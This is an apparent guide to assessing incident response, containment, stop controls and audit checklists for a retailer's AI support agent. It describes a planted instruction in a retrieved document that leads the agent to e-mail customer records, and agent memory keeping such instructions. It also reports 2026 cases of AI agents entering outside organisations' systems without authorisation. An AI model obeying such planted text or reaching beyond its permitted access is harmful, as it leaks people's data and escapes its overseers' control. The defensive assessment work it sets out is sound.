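NIST's 2012 guide described response as a four-phase loop that a separate team carried out, usually within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues replaced the guide in April 2025 because incidents now happen often and can take weeks or months to recover from. They spread the work across six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and want staff to share many lessons immediately instead of after recovery. They also dropped the detailed procedures, which change too quickly for a fixed document. A scope document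 can cite their recommendations by identifier, such as RS.MI-01.R1 on manual containment, but the assessors have to write the tests.

**Ownership and authority.** A response policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down a system. Nelson and colleagues note that leaders may keep the decision to shut down critical services for themselves. At the retailer, that could mean trying to wake a director while customer records are leaking. The duty analyst should be able to stop any tool, or the whole agent, on her own authority, because a mistaken stop at night leaves some chats unanswered, while a leak can't be undone. The head of security can decide when the agent or tool restarts. To test this, the assessor phones the duty number at three on a Sunday morning, asks who may stop the agent, and checks that this person's account has permission to do so.

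**Triage.** Nelson and colleagues suggest handling incidents by priority rather than in order of arrival, using factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on data, how far the activity has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover. The assessor can give the analyst three reports at once (slow refunds, a leaked record and a customer's complaint about a strange e-mail) and ask her to rank them. A good analyst will notice that the complaint may be related to the leak. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, so the assessor should write to the retailer's published security address on a Friday evening and time the first human reply.

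**Containment.** Each containment measure needs its own test, because a button that works for one component may leave another running.

| Measure | Test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool | Call it directly with the agent's credential and expect a refusal. | Another tool can do the same thing, such as a refund tool that sends its own e-mails. |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Try every credential in the inventory after revocation. | A session opened earlier stays valid until it expires. |
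| Roll back the model | Switch to the previous version and check the version in the next log entry. | The provider has withdrawn that version. |
| Roll back the system prompt | Restore the old text, then check both new and open conversations. | Open conversations keep the newer text. |
| Roll back the document store | Restore a copy from before the planted page and search for the page. | The nightly import brings it back. |
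| Isolate memory | Put a harmless marker in memory, isolate it, and look for the marker in the model's next input. | A second copy feeds the agent, or staff delete the memory and lose the evidence. |

Memory here means notes that an agent keeps between conversations. An agent that saves a planted instruction in its notes can still follow it after the original page is gone. The retailer should make the notes unreadable to the agent but keep them for investigators.

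The revocation test belongs in the scope as a separate item. A retailer could meet the AISVS draft's requirements on alerts and escalation, and rotate its agent's credentials on schedule as version 1.0 requires, but still be unable to revoke a credential at short notice.

Nelson and colleagues suggest considering automatic containment for certain actions, and also authorising outside providers to act on the organisation's behalf, provided incident handlers can still choose actions by hand. They also suggest deciding how long each measure may last. An emergency workaround might be limited to hours and a temporary one to two weeks. Without a limit, a tool that an analyst disabled in a hurry may stay off for months, or an engineer may turn it back on without telling anyone.

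Rolling back a component can destroy evidence of what happened to it. The retailer should first copy the planted page, the import record, the affected traces, the memory and the current versions of the model and prompt, before changing any of them. This should take minutes, and the analyst can disable the e-mail tool beforehand because that doesn't alter any of this evidence. Nelson and colleagues also want responders to record their own actions and protect the integrity and origin of what they collect, though they accept that formal chain-of-custody procedures may not be necessary for every incident. An organisation can sometimes learn more by letting an attacker continue in an isolated environment, but they warn that delaying containment can be dangerous and say responders should consult the lawyers first. The assessor can ask for the evidence file from a past incident and try to establish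 who collected each item, when, and whether it has changed since.

Responders should check back-ups for signs of compromise before restoring them, and test the restored system before customers use it again. Rerunning the conversation is a slow way to test the system. If a planted page triggers an e-mail one time in fifty, the retailer needs 149 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen below that. A check in the e-mail tool that refuses any recipient not on the customer's file needs only a few tests, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The assessor should ask who declares the incident over and on what written criteria.

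Most companies can produce a list of improvements after an incident, but an action marked "complete" in a spreadsheet only records someone's claim that it was done. The assessor should pick two past incidents and, for each, run the test that would have failed at the time. If the retailer reported adding a recipient check after the kettle incident, she should try to send a record to a stranger.

### A two-hour tabletop exercise

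In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching any live system. Cyber Daily reported that international cyber agencies recently advised organisations to test their response plans, train their teams and focus on containing incidents quickly. For the retailer, the participants are the duty analyst, an engineer, the support manager, the head of security and the company lawyer. One assessor runs the exercise and another records the time of each decision. Nelson and colleagues recommend also involving critical service providers. If the model provider declines, an assessor can play its part, relying only on the provider's commitments in the contract.

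Participants may use their real plans, contact lists and contracts. If a participant says "We'd call the provider", the answer counts only if someone finds the provider's number. The assessor has prepared log extracts but hands one over only when a participant asks for a record the retailer actually keeps.

In the exercise, the poisoned document is a supplier's cleaning guide for a coffee machine, imported on Sunday night. The first ten minutes are for explaining the rules.

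| Minute | Scenario time | Event | Question | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tuesday 16:40 | An alert reports that the agent e-mailed a customer's record to an unknown address. | Is this an incident, and who leads? | Within five minutes, the group applies its written criteria, names a lead and opens an incident record. |
| 20 | Tuesday 16:52 | The analyst confirms the leak, and a second record goes out. The support manager reports slow refunds. | What do you stop, and who may stop it? | The group disables the e-mail tool before discussing the cause, and shows that the analyst has permission. |
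| 35 | Tuesday 17:10 | An engineer finds the hidden instruction and offers to delete the guide. | What do you save first? | The group copies the guide, import record and traces, and pauses deletion of the conversations. |
| 50 | Tuesday 17:45 | The logs list 46 conversations that retrieved the guide, 12 of which sent a record out. | Whose data has left? | The group identifies the 12, checks them against the delivery company's list and searches the supplier's other documents. |
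| 65 | Tuesday 18:30 | Three of the 12 customers live in France. A journalist calls. | Whom must you tell, and by when? | The group writes down Friday 16:52 as the regulator's deadline, and names the sender and one spokesperson. |
| 80 | Wednesday 02:10 | The nightly import has finished. | Is the guide back? | Someone had already paused the import or blocked the supplier's page. |
| 90 | Wednesday 09:00 | A clerk finds a warning from the model provider, sent to the general support address at 18:05 on Tuesday. | Why did nobody read it, and what do you need from the provider? | The group phones the incident contact in the contract and lists the logs it wants. |
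| 100 | Wednesday 14:00 | The support manager wants e-mail back before the evening rush. | What has to be true first? | The group applies written recovery criteria, and a named person decides. |
| 110 | Review | The assessor reads out the times of the decisions. | What will you change? | Every action has an owner, a date and a test. |

If the group misses a step, the assessor notes the failure and supplies the missing fact so that the exercise can continue. She should report each row separately, because a total of seven passes out of nine would not show whether either failure was serious, such as leaving the e-mail tool on.

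A tabletop exercise tests whether people know what to do and can find the information they need. It can't establish that the stop control works, because everyone in the room may believe it does and be wrong.

### Stopping the agent for real

The scope document should add one live test of a complete stop:

During a quiet hour and without warning, the assessor asks the duty analyst to stop the agent. The agent must stop acting within fifteen minutes of the request. No queued task may run, during the stop or after restart, until a person has reviewed it.

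The engineers first try the stop on a test copy. On the live system, the assessors start twenty tasks for invented customers and queue ten more, including a delayed e-mail and a refund that the software is due to retry. Real customers who write during the stop should see a message telling them how to reach a person.

The stop mechanism has to work outside the model. A chat message telling the agent to stop is just more input, which a manipulated agent may ignore. The orchestration software should refuse new tasks, discard model replies that arrive after the stop, and block further tool calls. Revoking the tools' credentials is a backup if that software fails.

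The assessor uses records outside the agent, such as the refund ledger and the delivery company's list of sent messages, to measure the last effect. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The assessor asks the analyst to stop the agent. |
| 10:03:20 | The analyst uses the control, and the screen shows "stopped". |
| 10:04:05 | The refund service pays a refund that was already under way. |
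| 10:17:40 | The delivery company sends the last e-mail from its own queue. |
| 11:00:00 | The engineers restart the agent. |
| 11:00:09 | Four of the ten waiting tasks resume without review. |

The retailer meets neither condition. The last action came 17 minutes and 40 seconds after the request, though the screen suggested a stop after little more than three minutes. The analyst took 200 seconds to use the control, and an agent sending one e-mail every five seconds would send forty in that time. The delivery company's queue may be the easiest part to fix, if the company lets customers cancel unsent messages.

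Holding the queued tasks until someone has reviewed them is better than deleting the queue. Deleting it would prevent the tasks from resuming but would also lose honest customers' requests and possibly evidence. After the test, the assessor compares the ledger with the log, because a stop can interrupt a task between paying a refund and recording the outcome. She should repeat the test once at night with a different analyst.

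### What the incidents of 2026 suggest

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems. Most of these agents were in testing or training, so the cases are better evidence about detection and notification than about AI shop assistants.

The Medicare case has the best public timeline, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, without the usual safeguards of public models, when it opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was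 in the United States. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

| Interval, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the e-mail to the first time anyone at the agency looked at it | Almost 36 hours |
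| From the e-mail to confirmation of the weakness | 5 days |
| From the e-mail to the Prime Minister's office being told | 9 days |

OpenAI's notice came 83 days after the access, or 84 using the US date for the access and the Australian date for the notice. About two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI recorded the problem, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the time after that. A scope should therefore set separate time limits for finding an agent's unauthorised action and for telling the affected organisation.

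OpenAI wrote to an agency address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's home affairs minister said AI had cut the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation to about ten hours. If that is roughly right, checking an inbox once a day is too slow. The retailer's scope should require a monitored address and a telephone number that someone answers at night.

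Services Australia had also been warned about its incident management. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that auditors rated it "partly effective" and that the agency agreed to ten recommendations from ANAO, the national audit office. This gives assessors good reason to check whether an organisation has done what it agreed to after its last audit, though it doesn't show that Services Australia neglected the recommendations or that following them would have exposed the agent.

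OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models live during tests, with an alarm for unplanned contact with the internet. He credited this monitoring with getting a notice about another intrusion to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is the company's own account, but assessors can test such an alarm by having an agent contact a harmless address outside its permitted list.

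Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publicly disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked on 11–13 July. OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until it traced the attack to them on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A deployer should be able to tell an outsider whether its agent was responsible for an action. The assessor can test this by giving the retailer's analyst only the time and destination of one test e-mail, and an hour to find the task that sent it.

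Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By that date, a company that kept its logs for ninety days would have deleted all its records from April. Infobae reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A scope could require the organisation to run this kind of search whenever a similar company reports an incident. It should also include test environments that can reach the internet, because an agent in one can still affect outside systems.

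Staff may know about an incident before the company discloses it. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted it needed to be more transparent. OpenAI also filed an incident report with EU regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). Assessors can ask a deployer to record each decision on whether to disclose an incident, including the date, the reasons and who made it. Staff also need a way to report an incident without going through a manager who wants to keep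 it quiet.

### Who tells whom, and how fast

Legal deadlines vary by country, industry and type of harm. Nelson and colleagues note that new notification rules appear often, and recommend designating people to contact regulators and the police. The retailer's lawyer should keep a table like this one up to date. The limits marked "contract" or "policy" are invented.

| Who tells whom | Deadline | Basis |
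|---|---|---|
| Duty analyst tells the incident lead | 15 minutes after confirming a leak | Policy |
| Model provider or delivery company tells the retailer | 24 hours after first suspecting an incident | Contract; the GDPR requires notice "without undue delay" from companies that process data for others |
| Retailer tells the data-protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | GDPR |
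| Retailer tells the customers affected | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | GDPR |
| Retailer tells an outside organisation that its agent has entered | 24 hours after confirming it | Policy |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system tells the authorities about a serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware at the latest; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Act |

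The last row probably doesn't apply to the retailer. The GDPR's 72 hours include nights and weekends, and the first notice may be incomplete if the rest follows. In the tabletop exercise, the 72 hours start when the analyst confirms the leak at 16:52, not when the lawyer hears of it at 18:30. The European Commission has proposed lengthening the limit to 96 hours, so the lawyer should check the current text.

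These legal periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a retailer that overlooks a leak for 45 days can still notify the authority on time. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI's notice would have been due by about 15 August. It came 26 days after that. Companies could instead decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

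Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review in November. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is to "consider" mandatory incident reporting, although press reports described it as settled. Head Topics noted that the length of the reporting period was still unclear at the time, but companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. A scope document written now should include its own time limit for reporting and replace it when the law provides a shorter one.

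Contracts have to cover what the law leaves vague. Nelson and colleagues want them to define how information flows, who may act for the organisation and what a provider may share with its other customers. The retailer should ask for a notification deadline that starts when the provider suspects an incident, since confirmation can take weeks. It should also ask for a contact who answers at night, a promise to preserve logs on request, and permission to share those logs with its own assessors and regulators. The contract should state whether the provider may suspend the retailer's account without asking, which could stop an attack but would also shut down the support chat.

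Providers differ in which logs they release, so this table is only a starting point for negotiation.

| Provider's record | What the retailer can reasonably expect |
|---|---|
| Time, request number, model version and token count | Usually available, and the retailer should already have its own copy |
| Access key and network address used for each request | Worth insisting on, because they can reveal a stolen key |
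| Changes to account settings, keys and users | Often available to business customers |
| Decisions by the provider's filters | The decision, but perhaps not the rule behind it |
| Text of requests and replies | Only until the provider deletes it, and never under zero retention |
| Provider employees' access to the retailer's data | Only if the contract grants it |
| Other customers' requests | No, though the provider can say whether it has seen the same attack elsewhere |

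The assessors can test these terms before an incident. The retailer sends one harmless request through the agent, then asks the provider's incident contact for every record of it, giving only the request number. The assessors time the reply and compare the records with the retailer's own log. If the provider takes nine days to reply, or passes the inquiry to its sales team, the retailer can renegotiate before a real incident, when it would need the records within 72 hours.

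## How audits use checklists

By late November the retailer's assessors will have run dozens of tests, and the board will want to know what the results mean before it votes on the refund limit. Most auditors use a checklist for this work, a fixed list of requirements that they check one at a time. The reliability of each finding depends on how the auditor reached it.

### One item, from selection to retest

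The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. Item LOG-09 reads "Generate audit records containing relevant security information." After the kettle incident, the retailer adopted a rule that the agent may not send e-mail without a support worker's approval. The assessors select LOG-09 to find out whether they can prove from the log that staff followed this rule.

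LOG-09 is so general that almost any log would satisfy it, so the assessors have to tailor it to this system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) suggest checking for the event type, timestamp, actor and source, and for identifiers that link a user's actions. The assessors add the approver, the time of approval and a hash of the approved message. The retailer passes if every e-mail sent since the rule took effect on 7 September was approved before it was sent and matches the hash of the approved message. Both sides add the tailored item to the scope document as "Logging 3" before they sign it, so that neither can change it later to fit the test results.

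Two weeks before the tests, the assessor sends an evidence request for the written rule, the delivery company's list of e-mails sent from 7 to 13 September, that week's log entries with all their fields, and records from any other system where support workers might note an approval. She names specific records because a request for "evidence of logging" would probably have brought her the logging policy and a screenshot of a dashboard.

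The delivery company lists 1,000 e-mails, but the log has entries for only 960 of them, and none has an approval field. The assessor then watches a support worker approve one test message and refuse another. The approved message produces an ordinary entry without the worker's name, and the refused one produces no entry. The support manager confirms that the approval screen discards its data once a message is sent and that no other system keeps it.

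The rating depends on whether the retailer meets the requirement and how much a failure matters. The retailer plainly doesn't meet this one. Without approval records, it has little chance of knowing about any harm, but an engineer might still argue for a low severity because no harm is known. The scope document should therefore define the severity levels. Here "high" includes any gap that prevents the retailer from establishing whether customer data left the company without permission.

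The retailer sees a draft of the finding. It can correct factual errors, for example by showing the assessor a ticket system they missed, and add a reply. It shouldn't be able to negotiate the rating.

### The finding in full

Under US government auditing standards, a finding has four elements: criteria (what should be the case), condition (what is the case), cause, and effect. Engineers can use the other rows to see what to repair, and the board can use them to see what remains unknown.

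| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | The retailer cannot establish whether staff approved the agent's e-mails |
| Reference | Finding 4; scope line Logging 3; AICM v1.1, LOG-09 |
| Criteria | Every e-mail the agent sends must have a logged approval by a support worker, earlier than the sending time, with a hash that matches the message sent. |
| Condition | The log has no approval field. No other system keeps approvals. |
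| Evidence | All 960 log entries for e-mails sent from 7 to 13 September 2026; two test messages on 10 November; interview with the support manager on the same day. |
| Cause | Engineers added the approval screen after the kettle incident but kept the earlier log format. Nobody was responsible for checking the format against new rules. |
| Effect | If a customer's record reaches a stranger, the retailer cannot tell whether a worker approved the message or the agent bypassed the approval screen. |
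| Rating | Requirement not met. Severity: high. |
| Limits | The evidence does not show that any e-mail went out without approval. The retailer cannot recover approvals from before the repair. Finding 3 covers the forty e-mails without a log entry. |
| Recommendation | Record the approver, decision, time and message hash at the approval screen. Have the e-mail tool compute its own hash of each message it sends. Do not let the model write either record. |
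| Reply and owner | The retailer accepts the finding. The head of engineering will complete the repair by 11 December. |
| Retest | Match every e-mail in one full week to its approval. Send three test messages: one approved, one refused, one altered after approval. |
| Status | Open |

The "Limits" row keeps readers from mistaking "we can't tell" for "staff broke the rule", and shows the board that the repair will help only with future e-mails.

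On 11 December an engineer marks the repair as done. Under the alliance's item on remediation, application providers should have a plan for every finding, with an owner, a status, dates and evidence of completion, and someone should verify the fix after deployment. A week later the assessor matches all 1,020 of that week's e-mails to approvals, and every field is filled in. The refused message stays unsent and leaves a record. But when she changes the recipient of an approved message, the two hashes still match, because the e-mail tool copies its hash from the approval screen instead of computing one. She keeps the finding open, though she would have closed it if she had only checked that the field was filled in.

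She should also rerun the alert test for leaked records, because the log format has changed. If the retailer decides to leave a gap unfixed, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to look for a formal record that somebody accepted the risk. That record should name a person with the authority to accept it. For a finding rated high, that person is probably a director.

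### The AI Controls Matrix

*Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that AICM 1.1 came out in June 2026 with 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The article says the accompanying audit materials matter more than the larger number of controls. The first edition came out in 2025. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists wider coverage and a dedicated model security domain among the new edition's features.

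The logging domain has sixteen items and the incident domain ten. Most are short, and each leaves the retailer something to decide.

| Item | Words from the item | What the retailer still has to set |
|---|---|---|
| LOG-06 | "Use a reliable time source across all relevant information processing systems" | The largest acceptable difference between clocks |
| LOG-10 | "Protect audit records from unauthorized access, modification, and deletion" | Who must be unable to alter a refund entry |
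| LOG-14 | "provide immediate notification to the accountable party" when monitoring fails | How long a log may be silent before an alert |
| LOG-15 | "Log and monitor all input events (content and metadata)" | How long to keep customers' words, and who may read them |
| SEF-04 | "Exercise the incident response plans at planned intervals or upon significant changes" | Whether an exercise includes stopping the live agent |
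| SEF-07 | "timely and effective response to security incidents" | The number of minutes allowed for containment |
| SEF-08 | "Report material security breaches including any relevant supply chain breaches" | Which breaches are material, and the deadline |

Separate auditing guidelines cover each role in the supply chain. An application provider builds AI applications for end users, and an AI customer uses AI services. The retailer has both roles because it builds the support agent but rents the model. Its assessors should use the application provider's checklist for the agent and the customer's checklist for its dealings with the model provider. If the retailer had bought a finished agent, the vendor would be responsible for most of the application provider's checklist.

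The lists overlap heavily. For LOG-09, the customer's version repeats the application provider's ten checks on records and adds six. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* adapt the same item to training, evaluation and distribution, and add checks that logs identify the model version and capture version changes. Under LOG-01, they also include a check that logs capture human overrides of models in production. In the application provider's guidelines, the item closest to the retailer's problem is LOG-16, which covers outputs that a filter or a person has "overridden, rejected, or modified". An approved e-mail is none of these, so a log could satisfy that check by recording every refusal and correction and still contain no approvals. No logging item in the customer's or application provider's guidelines explicitly calls for an approval field.

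For all sixteen logging items, auditors are to interview the people responsible and inspect records. Some of these checks are useful, such as sampling a user's audit trail to see whether it is complete. But the logging guidelines don't include triggering an event and checking that it was logged, so the scope document has to add this test.

Some of the catalogue's text also needs correcting. Item IAM-18 requires a company to restrict an agent to the tools it needs, which may be the most important control in the catalogue for the retailer. But the customer's five audit steps for this item concern consent preferences, identity mapping and anonymisation, so an auditor could complete them all without finding out which tools the agent can use. LOG-08 covers removing sensitive data from logs. The auditor may skip this check if company policy forbids inspecting the logs, though she is allowed to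 use a test environment instead. At the retailer, she should insist on using the test environment.

### Two other kinds of list

AISVS, the OWASP standard that the retailer's scope document draws on, consists of narrower technical requirements. Each one begins "Verify that" and has a level. The draft's logging chapter also has a column for the responsible role. A companion wiki gives, for each of the 191 requirements, the threat it addresses, a way to verify it and the weaknesses of current tools. An engineer can usually turn an AISVS requirement into a test faster than an AICM item, because many AICM items concern policies and yearly reviews. AICM covers more of the organisation, including contracts and the remediation of findings.

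The two documents also conflict on what to log. LOG-15 and LOG-16 require a company to log the content of inputs and outputs, while the AISVS draft excludes prompts and replies by default. Both documents call for protecting sensitive data, so temporary encrypted storage might satisfy them. The retailer should still write down which requirement takes priority, because otherwise two competent assessors could report opposite findings about the same log.

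MTSI's *Adaptive AI Risk & Assurance Framework Assessment Checklist* is a form that assessors fill in, intended particularly for critical applications such as weapon systems and healthcare devices. Each row has a question, a rating and space for evidence. A rating of "yes" means that a practice is fully implemented and effective, "partial" that it is incomplete or deficient, and "no" that it is absent. "Not applicable" requires a justification. The assessor may also enter a decimal such as 0.2.

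Item 3.6.3 of this form is the closest match to the missing approvals. It is a single question about whether AI systems log decisions, human interventions and relevant context. The retailer logs the agent's actions and much of the context, but not approvals, so an assessor would probably answer "partial". She would give the same answer for a company that logs every approval but in the wrong time zone. Only the evidence column can show the difference, and board summaries usually omit it.

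The form has its own errors. The incident section repeatedly has "Incident Rating" in place of what must be "incident response", apparently from a careless search and replace. It also gives NIST's control IR-5 two different names. An assessor who copies such references into a report will have trouble defending them, so she should check each one against the original catalogue.

### How an average hides a gap

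Suppose an assessor rates two companies on the 26 logging and incident items in AICM, giving one point for "yes", half for "partial" and nothing for "no". The retailer gets 25 yeses and a "partial" for LOG-09, which is 25.5 out of 26, or 98 per cent. A competitor records every approval but has six policies overdue for their yearly review. It gets 20 yeses and six partials, which is 23 out of 26, or 88 per cent. The retailer scores ten percentage points higher, even though it can't tell whether a person approved any of its e-mails.

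| Rating of LOG-09 | Retailer's score |
|---|---|
| Partial | 25.5/26 = 98% |
| No | 25/26 = 96% |
| No, with triple weight | 25/28 = 89% |
| Not applicable | 25/25 = 100% |

Even with a "no" on the item, the retailer scores higher than its competitor. If the item counts triple, both score 25 out of 28. Marking it "not applicable" removes it from the scoring and gives the retailer a perfect score, so an assessor should read the justification for every "not applicable" before she reads the total.

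A catalogue also implicitly weights topics by how it divides its subject. LOG-02 and LOG-10 both cover the protection of logs, and LOG-04 covers access to them. A well-secured log store therefore earns about three points, while approvals earn a fraction of one.

The remedy is to decide before the tests which items the retailer must pass whatever its total score. For this agent, those could be the approval record, the ability to stop the agent and the alert for leaked records. The US government took a similar approach when it set four tiers for event logging at federal agencies in 2021. An agency that only partly meets the most critical requirements stays in the lowest tier, "not effective", however much else it has done. This hides progress, because an agency one log short of the next tier gets the same label as one that has barely started. Listing the failed items under the tier or score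 mostly solves this.

### Who fills in the list, and who checks it

The same 26 questions can produce very different evidence depending on who answers them.

| Use | Who fills it in | Who checks it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The team that runs the agent, or internal auditors | Internal auditors or another team | Managers and the board |
| Vendor questionnaire | The vendor | The customer's security staff, if they have time | The customer |
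| Procurement | Competing bidders | The buyer, who can write answers into the contract | The buyer |
| Certification | The company prepares the evidence | A certification body that the company pays | Customers who may never meet the auditor |
| Legally required audit | The company or its auditor, depending on the law | An auditor, and sometimes the regulator | The regulator, and sometimes the public |

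An internal reviewer knows where to look but may have to criticise her own manager. A vendor filling in a questionnaire wants the sale and is likely to answer yes to a question like "Do you log tool calls?" A buyer does better to ask for the log of one sample task, with every field, and to make that format a term of the contract. Buyers have more influence during procurement than they will have later, and OWASP suggests citing specific AISVS requirements when evaluating vendors.

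The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry that contains several of these kinds of evidence. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire on how it implements AICM, without a third-party audit, according to the alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. It can also submit the answers to an automated service, Valid-AI-ted, for a score and a badge. Level 2 adds third-party assurance, which at its launch in November 2025 meant a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, according to the alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now also lists routes through ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2.

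The quality of the registry's cloud self-assessments had varied, and readers often had to interpret them, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025). The automated service addresses this problem, but it evaluates the company's written answers, so it can detect a vague answer more easily than a false one. It also returns advice on how to improve, and members could resubmit answers to the cloud version without limit. For a company that scores badly, rewriting the answers is quicker than fixing the controls. A buyer should treat the badge as a sign that the questionnaire is worth reading.

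An outside auditor is only partly independent if the company under audit chooses and pays her. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in which some plants got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and subject to rechecks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, and the quality of logging is harder to measure than emissions from a chimney. Still, the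 results are a good reason for the retailer's board, rather than its head of engineering, to choose and pay the assessors, and for a second assessor to repeat a few tests.

### The argument for checklists, premise by premise

The usual case for relying on a completed checklist can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The main risks are known.
2. The items on the list capture those risks.
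3. The answers are true.
4. A company that meets the items has a lower risk of serious harm.

If all four hold, a company with a good result is safer than it would otherwise have been.

Sceptics tend to underrate the claim that the risks in logging and response are already known. Equifax's expired certificate and Target's unanswered alert were ordinary faults that an old checklist would have covered. The claim is weaker for agents, whose tools and permissions change faster than checklists do. AICM needed a new edition within about a year, and OWASP is already working on the next version after AISVS 1.0.

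Some checklist items capture the risks better than others. LOG-14 closely fits the nine days without refund logging, because auditors must look for ways to detect dropped events and notify someone at once. IAM-18 names the right risk but has the wrong audit steps, and no single item covers the approval field. Tailoring the checklist to the company is usually better than adding items, because a list that included every company's rules would be too long to check properly.

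The weakest assumption behind a checklist is probably that the answers are true, because the people who answer often gain from saying yes. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, of misleading customers about whether they complied with security and privacy rules. TechCrunch reported that the accusations included fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny. Delve denied the accusations, called the post misleading, and said that it offers automation and templates while independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. An anonymous post does not establish that any of this happened. With any supplier, though, a buyer can pick one control from the report, ask for the dated record behind it, and ask the audit firm what it did to test that control.

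Even true answers on a checklist may not lower the risk, though the evidence for this is modest. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared US hospitals that attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic records that included security with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose before they fell, and the study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. The rise in accidental breaches may partly reflect better detection, since hospitals that start looking for breaches will find more of them.

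Cyber Essentials is a British certification for basic security. The UK government cites insurance data in which organisations with its controls made 92 per cent fewer claims. The certificate may account for only part of the difference, because careful companies are more likely both to seek one and to avoid breaches. The figure is also of little use in judging the retailer's log, because logging isn't among the scheme's five controls.

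Certificates can also attract less trustworthy applicants. Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a seal from the privacy company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and the requirements were easy enough for them to meet. Another seal, with stricter requirements, did not show this pattern. A buyer should therefore find out how often applicants fail before giving a certificate much weight.

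Together, these studies suggest that certification can reduce some breaches, and that the effect depends heavily on how hard the certificate is to get. None of them concerns AI agents or tests whether a logging checklist shortens an investigation.

### What checklists do well

Even if most of these criticisms are right, there is still a good case for checklists. With a common list, a buyer comparing five vendors can put their answers to LOG-14 side by side and see that two have no alarm for missing logs. Without one, each vendor would describe whatever it does best. The comparison is useful even if she doesn't trust the scores, because she can use it to decide where to test.

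Lists also catch omissions. The Singapore government's logging controls leave out clocks and an alarm for missing logs, but AICM has an item for each, so a retailer that compared the two lists would find both gaps in an afternoon. Skilled people also forget routine steps under pressure. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals introduced a nineteen-item checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths when hospitals across Ontario adopted such lists. Critics of that study suspect that many teams ticked the boxes without changing what they did. If so, the two results are compatible, and a checklist helps mainly when people carry out its steps.

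The strongest argument for checklists is probably that they set a minimum standard for weak organisations. If a company has no log retention, no incident contact and no owner for alerts, anyone with a checklist can find these gaps in a morning, and a manager can fix some of them the same week.

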